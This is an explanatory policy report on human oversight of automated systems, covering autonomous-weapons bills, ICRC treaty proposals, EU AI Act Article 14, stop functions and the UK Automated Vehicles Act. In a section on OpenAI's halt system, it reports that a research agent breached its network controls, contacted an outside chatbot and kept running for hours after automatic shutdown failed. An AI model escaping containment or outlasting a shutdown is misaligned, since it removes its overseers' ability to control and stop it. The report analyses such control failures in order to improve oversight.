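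### The Senate committee's draft

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the Pentagon's review process into law and add more detailed requirements. These provisions closely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the main text. The draft does not try to stop autonomous weapons, as it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

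Several of its requirements are hard to meet without a link:

| The weapon must have | What it could do while jammed |
|---|---|
| Supervision by an operator | Nothing, until the link returns |
| A means of intervention or termination | End the attack when a preset time runs out |
| A fail-safe that enables manual control | Fly back to where it last had a signal |
| Monitoring data for its controllers | Store the data and send it later |
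| Records of how it selected targets | Pass them to another drone before it explodes |

If these requirements apply only to design, a weapon that can be jammed could easily meet them. A stop button that works in peacetime tests but fails when the enemy jams it would be enough. If they instead require that the operator be able to use the controls throughout the attack, they would rule out almost any weapon they cover that might lose its link. Depending on which weapons they cover, they could even rule out ordinary homing missiles. The committee probably did not mean that, because it wants the military to use more autonomy.

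Congress could avoid both results by specifying what a weapon must do when it loses contact. The weapon could continue against a target that a person had already selected, but only for a limited time, and would otherwise have to abort. This would put the dropped 2012 clause into law and add a deadline. It would also give "fail-safe" a clear meaning, since a drone that returns to where it had a signal gives its operator a chance to take over again.

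The draft leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" nearly as vague as before. It lists equipment a weapon must have but, as NOTUS points out, does not describe what the judgment would involve. An operator could have every control in the table and still approve a target after looking at it for two seconds.

Two other provisions may prove more useful. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show how often weapons do something unexpected after losing contact. Its testing office would also have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt. Such testing is especially important for a jammed weapon because nobody can correct it in flight. But this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

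The draft had not reached the full Senate when NOTUS reported on it in the summer. The House has a separate bill, H.R. 8800, which went to the floor for debate and amendments, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*. Both chambers must agree on one text before the requirements can bind the Pentagon, and these negotiations often remove provisions that only one chamber wanted.

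### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a treaty with stricter rules, but it defines an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes one as a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Both definitions exclude a weapon that only locks onto a target chosen beforehand, so a jammed drone can finish an attack on a lorry its operator had already chosen without counting as an autonomous weapon.

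The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and those whose behaviour users cannot adequately understand or predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to certain types of target and limit the duration, area and scale of their use. They could operate only where there were no civilians or civilian objects. People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Where necessary, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

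These limits exist because a commander who cannot choose each target has to judge every possible attack in advance. That judgment has to hold for the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active, and allow for changes the commander could reasonably foresee. In the tank example, a commander might manage this for 3 square kilometres of open ground over a few minutes, but it would be close to impossible for 79 square kilometres of farms, roads and villages.

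Limits on time and area can greatly reduce the number of civilian vehicles a weapon wrongly flags as targets, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the weapon's software wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles it sees, and four such vehicles come into view in each square kilometre every hour. If the weapon searches 25 square kilometres for an hour, it sees 100 civilian vehicles and wrongly flags two on average. If it searches one square kilometre for six minutes, it wrongly flags a vehicle only about once in 125 missions. A limit on scale, such as one attack per mission, also restricts the damage if the software is much less accurate than its makers thought.

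Limiting the type of target also makes it easier to establish that a target is lawful. A tank or a warship is military by nature, so recognising it is mostly enough. A house or a van becomes a military target only through its use or purpose, which software can rarely establish from its shape. The ICRC considers attacks on people especially difficult because a person's legal protection can change quickly, for example through surrender.

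Mines show what happens without such limits. The ICRC regards them as simple autonomous weapons because a mine explodes in response to whatever triggers it, whether a soldier or a child. It can remain active for years after the soldiers who laid it have left. Countries first restricted anti-personnel mines, and many, though not all, later joined a treaty banning them. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would rather follow the example of blinding lasers, which countries banned before armies used them widely.

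The ICRC's proposal is more practical than the Senate's list for dealing with jamming because it provides for self-destruction, which a weapon can carry out when its operators cannot reach it.

Armies will object most strongly to the rule about civilians. Read literally, it could stop an automatic air-defence battery from protecting a city, where automatic fire may save many lives. It would also prevent autonomous attacks on most supply roads. A country under invasion is unlikely to accept the rule if its enemy does not. The rule could instead allow local defence against missiles and restrict only weapons that search for targets. This would lose little of the protection for civilians and have a better chance of support.

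### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The agreement allows governments to draft rules but does not commit them to making those rules binding.

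Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted binding rules and set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others might view it less favourably.

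Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one country can block them. This favours vague wording such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", which governments can accept while interpreting it differently. A narrower rule about what a weapon must do when it loses contact might be easier to agree on. The United States had such a rule for its semi-autonomous weapons for ten years, and a military gains little from a drone that starts choosing new targets when its commanders can no longer reach it. But outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance, because drones that look identical may run different software.

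## Legal duties of human oversight and the stop function

The European Union already has a binding law on human oversight of AI, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this exemption covers the weapons that governments discussed in Geneva. Software that an army shares with a civilian police force is not exempt.

Article 14 sets out the Act's oversight duties, which apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and keeping electricity supplies safe. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

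Most of the machines in the earlier sections fall outside both groups. Trading algorithms are not on the list, and separate laws cover cars and aircraft. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, those laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course".

### When the duties begin

No company has to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were not in place on time.

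A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The exemption spares companies from redesigning working products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improvements that would count as significant.

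### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act would probably class an AI system that protects an electricity grid as high-risk. When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency drops. If it falls from the normal 50 hertz by half a hertz a second, it takes two seconds to reach 49 hertz, the level at which European grids start cutting off customers automatically. To try to prevent this, the AI system chooses a few large users to disconnect first, and no engineer could approve its choice in time.

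The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", so limits set beforehand are not enough by themselves. But the grid system is in use for months or years, and the paragraph does not require anyone to supervise each two-second decision. Engineers could meet the requirement by watching the system's performance, reviewing what it disconnected and changing its settings.

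Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. This covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The paragraph does not require anyone to act in real time, but an oversight arrangement that could not reduce any risk would not comply.

Advance limits fit best under the third paragraph, which allows two kinds of measure, separately or together. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, can build measures into the system. It can also identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. For example, the provider could cap how much power the grid system may disconnect and prevent it from cutting off hospitals, and the deployer could keep an engineer on duty.

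These measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting human oversight and other controls to different risks. Faster and more independent machines are the hardest for people to supervise. For a very fast system, it therefore usually makes more sense to tighten the limits on what it can do than to add a second engineer, who would also react too late.

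The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it for faults. They can learn the limits beforehand, but monitoring has to happen during use.
- They must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Training can provide this awareness, but a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.
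- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. This helps only if they have time to read it before it takes effect, or can still correct the result afterwards.
- They must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

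Human overseers can use part of their power to disregard an output before or after the system decides. The grid's engineers can switch the system off before risky maintenance, or reconnect a factory ten minutes after the system wrongly disconnects it, but they cannot override the decision in the two seconds when it matters. If an action cannot be reversed, such as releasing a toxic gas, people have to decide beforehand whether to let the system take it.

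The stop clause requires a control that works during use, but it sets no deadline. An engineer who presses the button after ten seconds is too late to stop the first decision but may still prevent the next. The safe state also needs thought, because switching the system off during an emergency could cause a blackout. A better fallback would be ordinary relays that disconnect preset groups of customers at preset frequencies.

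Only the fifth paragraph clearly puts people in the loop. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two people who each accept one false match in ten would together accept only one in a hundred, provided they make their mistakes independently. Advance approval cannot replace this check. But the requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

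For the grid system, the most workable reading of Article 14 is that built-in limits govern each decision while engineers oversee the system over its months of use. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" supports this reading, but no court has tested it. A system that sorts job applications should not get the same leniency, because an employer could nearly always wait a day for someone to check the results.

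### What a stop function needs

A stop button is only the last part of a stop function. The other parts have each been missing in at least one of the earlier cases:

| A stop needs | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A working channel | CrowdStrike could not send the corrected file to computers that kept crashing |
| Someone watching | Citigroup's monitoring team reported its problem 20 minutes after it ended |
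| Authority to act | Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router |
| A delay shorter than the harm | USS Gettysburg's missiles reached the jets before anyone ordered a ceasefire |
| A safe state to stop in | Waymo's stopped cars blocked emergency crews |

All five have to work at the same time. If each works in 95% of emergencies and they fail independently, the stop works in about 77%.

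Designers can reduce their dependence on the channel with a suitable fallback state, and can add automatic alarms for the person watching. Authority depends mostly on managers. The AI Act separately requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but an employee who expects to get in trouble for an expensive false alarm may still hesitate to stop the system.

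The delay has to include every step in the time-budget condition, but companies usually publish a figure for only the last one.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains its most capable models, from training to public release. During research, the company relies on a central halt system that can stop any job in which a model is producing output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops if the halt system goes down.

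That fallback suits model training because a halted job, like a parked rover, can wait. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a halt that works on the computers running the models and does not depend on researchers adding a stop function to each program. According to the report, the halt can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

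If an agent took 35 seconds to stop, it could take 350 more actions at a rate of ten a second. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and at the same rate they could take 3.5 million. Many agents are slower because they have to work out each step, but at one action every ten seconds, 10,000 agents would still take about 35,000.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave targets for the earlier steps. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. An agent taking ten actions a second could take about 36,000 in that hour, and about 350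 more in the final 35 seconds.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent in a restricted training environment found a gap in its network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

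At ten actions a second, that is about 100,000 actions in total. If a 35-second halt had followed the acknowledgement, the total would have been about 11,000. The faster halt would have prevented most of the actions, but nearly all the remaining ones would have come before anyone acknowledged the alert.

Even an instant halt cannot undo what an agent has already done. An agent can send a stolen password to a stranger in one action, and a program it has started elsewhere may keep running after the model's output stops. OpenAI therefore also trains its most capable models without internet access and continually tests the barriers that keep them offline. The September agent got past such a barrier, so the company needs both the barriers and an automatic shutdown that works before a person has finished reading the alert.

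### Oversight that people cannot carry out

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that laws should rely on human overseers without evidence that they can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms by public bodies. He argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because a government can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, even if that official almost never corrects it.

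Green wants the burden of proof reversed. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

His examples include risk scores for criminal courts, where a judge may have several minutes to think. If oversight often fails there, it is unlikely to work better when a person has two seconds.

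Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, accuracy and robustness as well as Article 14's rules on human oversight, so a provider cannot lawfully excuse a bad system just by adding a person. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in contending that there is no evidence that such oversight works. The Perseverance rover's drivers improved a route planned by an AI model because they had pictures the model had not seen and plenty of time to study them.

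Neither reply defeats Green's main point that someone should test the oversight before relying on it. A regulator could require providers to insert known errors during trials and count how many the overseers correct in time. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 20 wrong, and overseers catch a third of the errors in the trials. The regulator should then judge the system by the 13 or so errors that remain, and also count the correct decisions that overseers overturn. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not specify a test like this.

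### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator nearest to an accident to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the focus on those mistakes drew attention away from a system in which pilots got little practice flying by hand and then had to take control in an emergency.

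A later prosecution shows how unevenly the law can divide responsibility. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

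Vasquez was partly to blame for the crash. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a system that usually works. Holding both overseers and companies legally responsible gives overseers more reason to pay attention and companies more reason to give them a job that a person can do.

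It seems fair to blame someone for failing to intervene only to the extent that they had the information, time and authority to do so. By that standard, Vasquez and Uber share responsibility for Herzberg's death, while an engineer with two seconds to correct the grid system bears none. Article 14 could help an overseer in court because it places design duties on the provider. An engineer whose screen hid a fault could argue that the provider had broken the law, but the provider could respond that it had supplied a stop button and nobody pressed it.

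### A company in place of the driver

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids part of this problem by not treating a passenger as an overseer. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car therefore does not legally count as self-driving if its maker relies on the person in the front seat to catch its mistakes.

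Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If its vehicles drive dangerously or break traffic laws, regulators can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding or falsifying important safety information can be a crime.

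Some authorised cars will still need a user-in-charge, a person who can take over the driving. While the car drives itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Cars that need no user-in-charge, including robotaxis, must have a licensed operator to oversee their journeys. If a robotaxi ran a red light in Leeds because a remote assistant had given it a wrong answer, regulators would first seek to hold the companies responsible.

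The Act protects people more by requiring vehicles to be approved beforehand than by making a company responsible. Responsibility does not by itself prevent a collision, and a rich company might treat fines as a business expense. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This gives regulators a standard for the whole vehicle, including its software and any remote staff, without assuming that someone could correct each decision.

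Elish's problem can return when the car asks the user-in-charge to take over. The Act requires the car to give enough notice, keep driving in the meantime and deal safely with a person who does not respond. Under United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, drivers normally get at least ten seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 313 metres. That may be enough for someone who has been watching the road but perhaps not for someone who has spent an hour reading. Once the notice period ends, the user-in-charge can be prosecuted like any other driver, so whether the arrangement is fair depends largely on how long that period is.

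In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so its penalties have yet to be tested. The approach suits cars because one company can reasonably be held responsible for a whole vehicle. An AI agent may combine one company's model, another's software and a customer's instructions, so lawmakers drafting a similar law would first have to decide which of them should be responsible.
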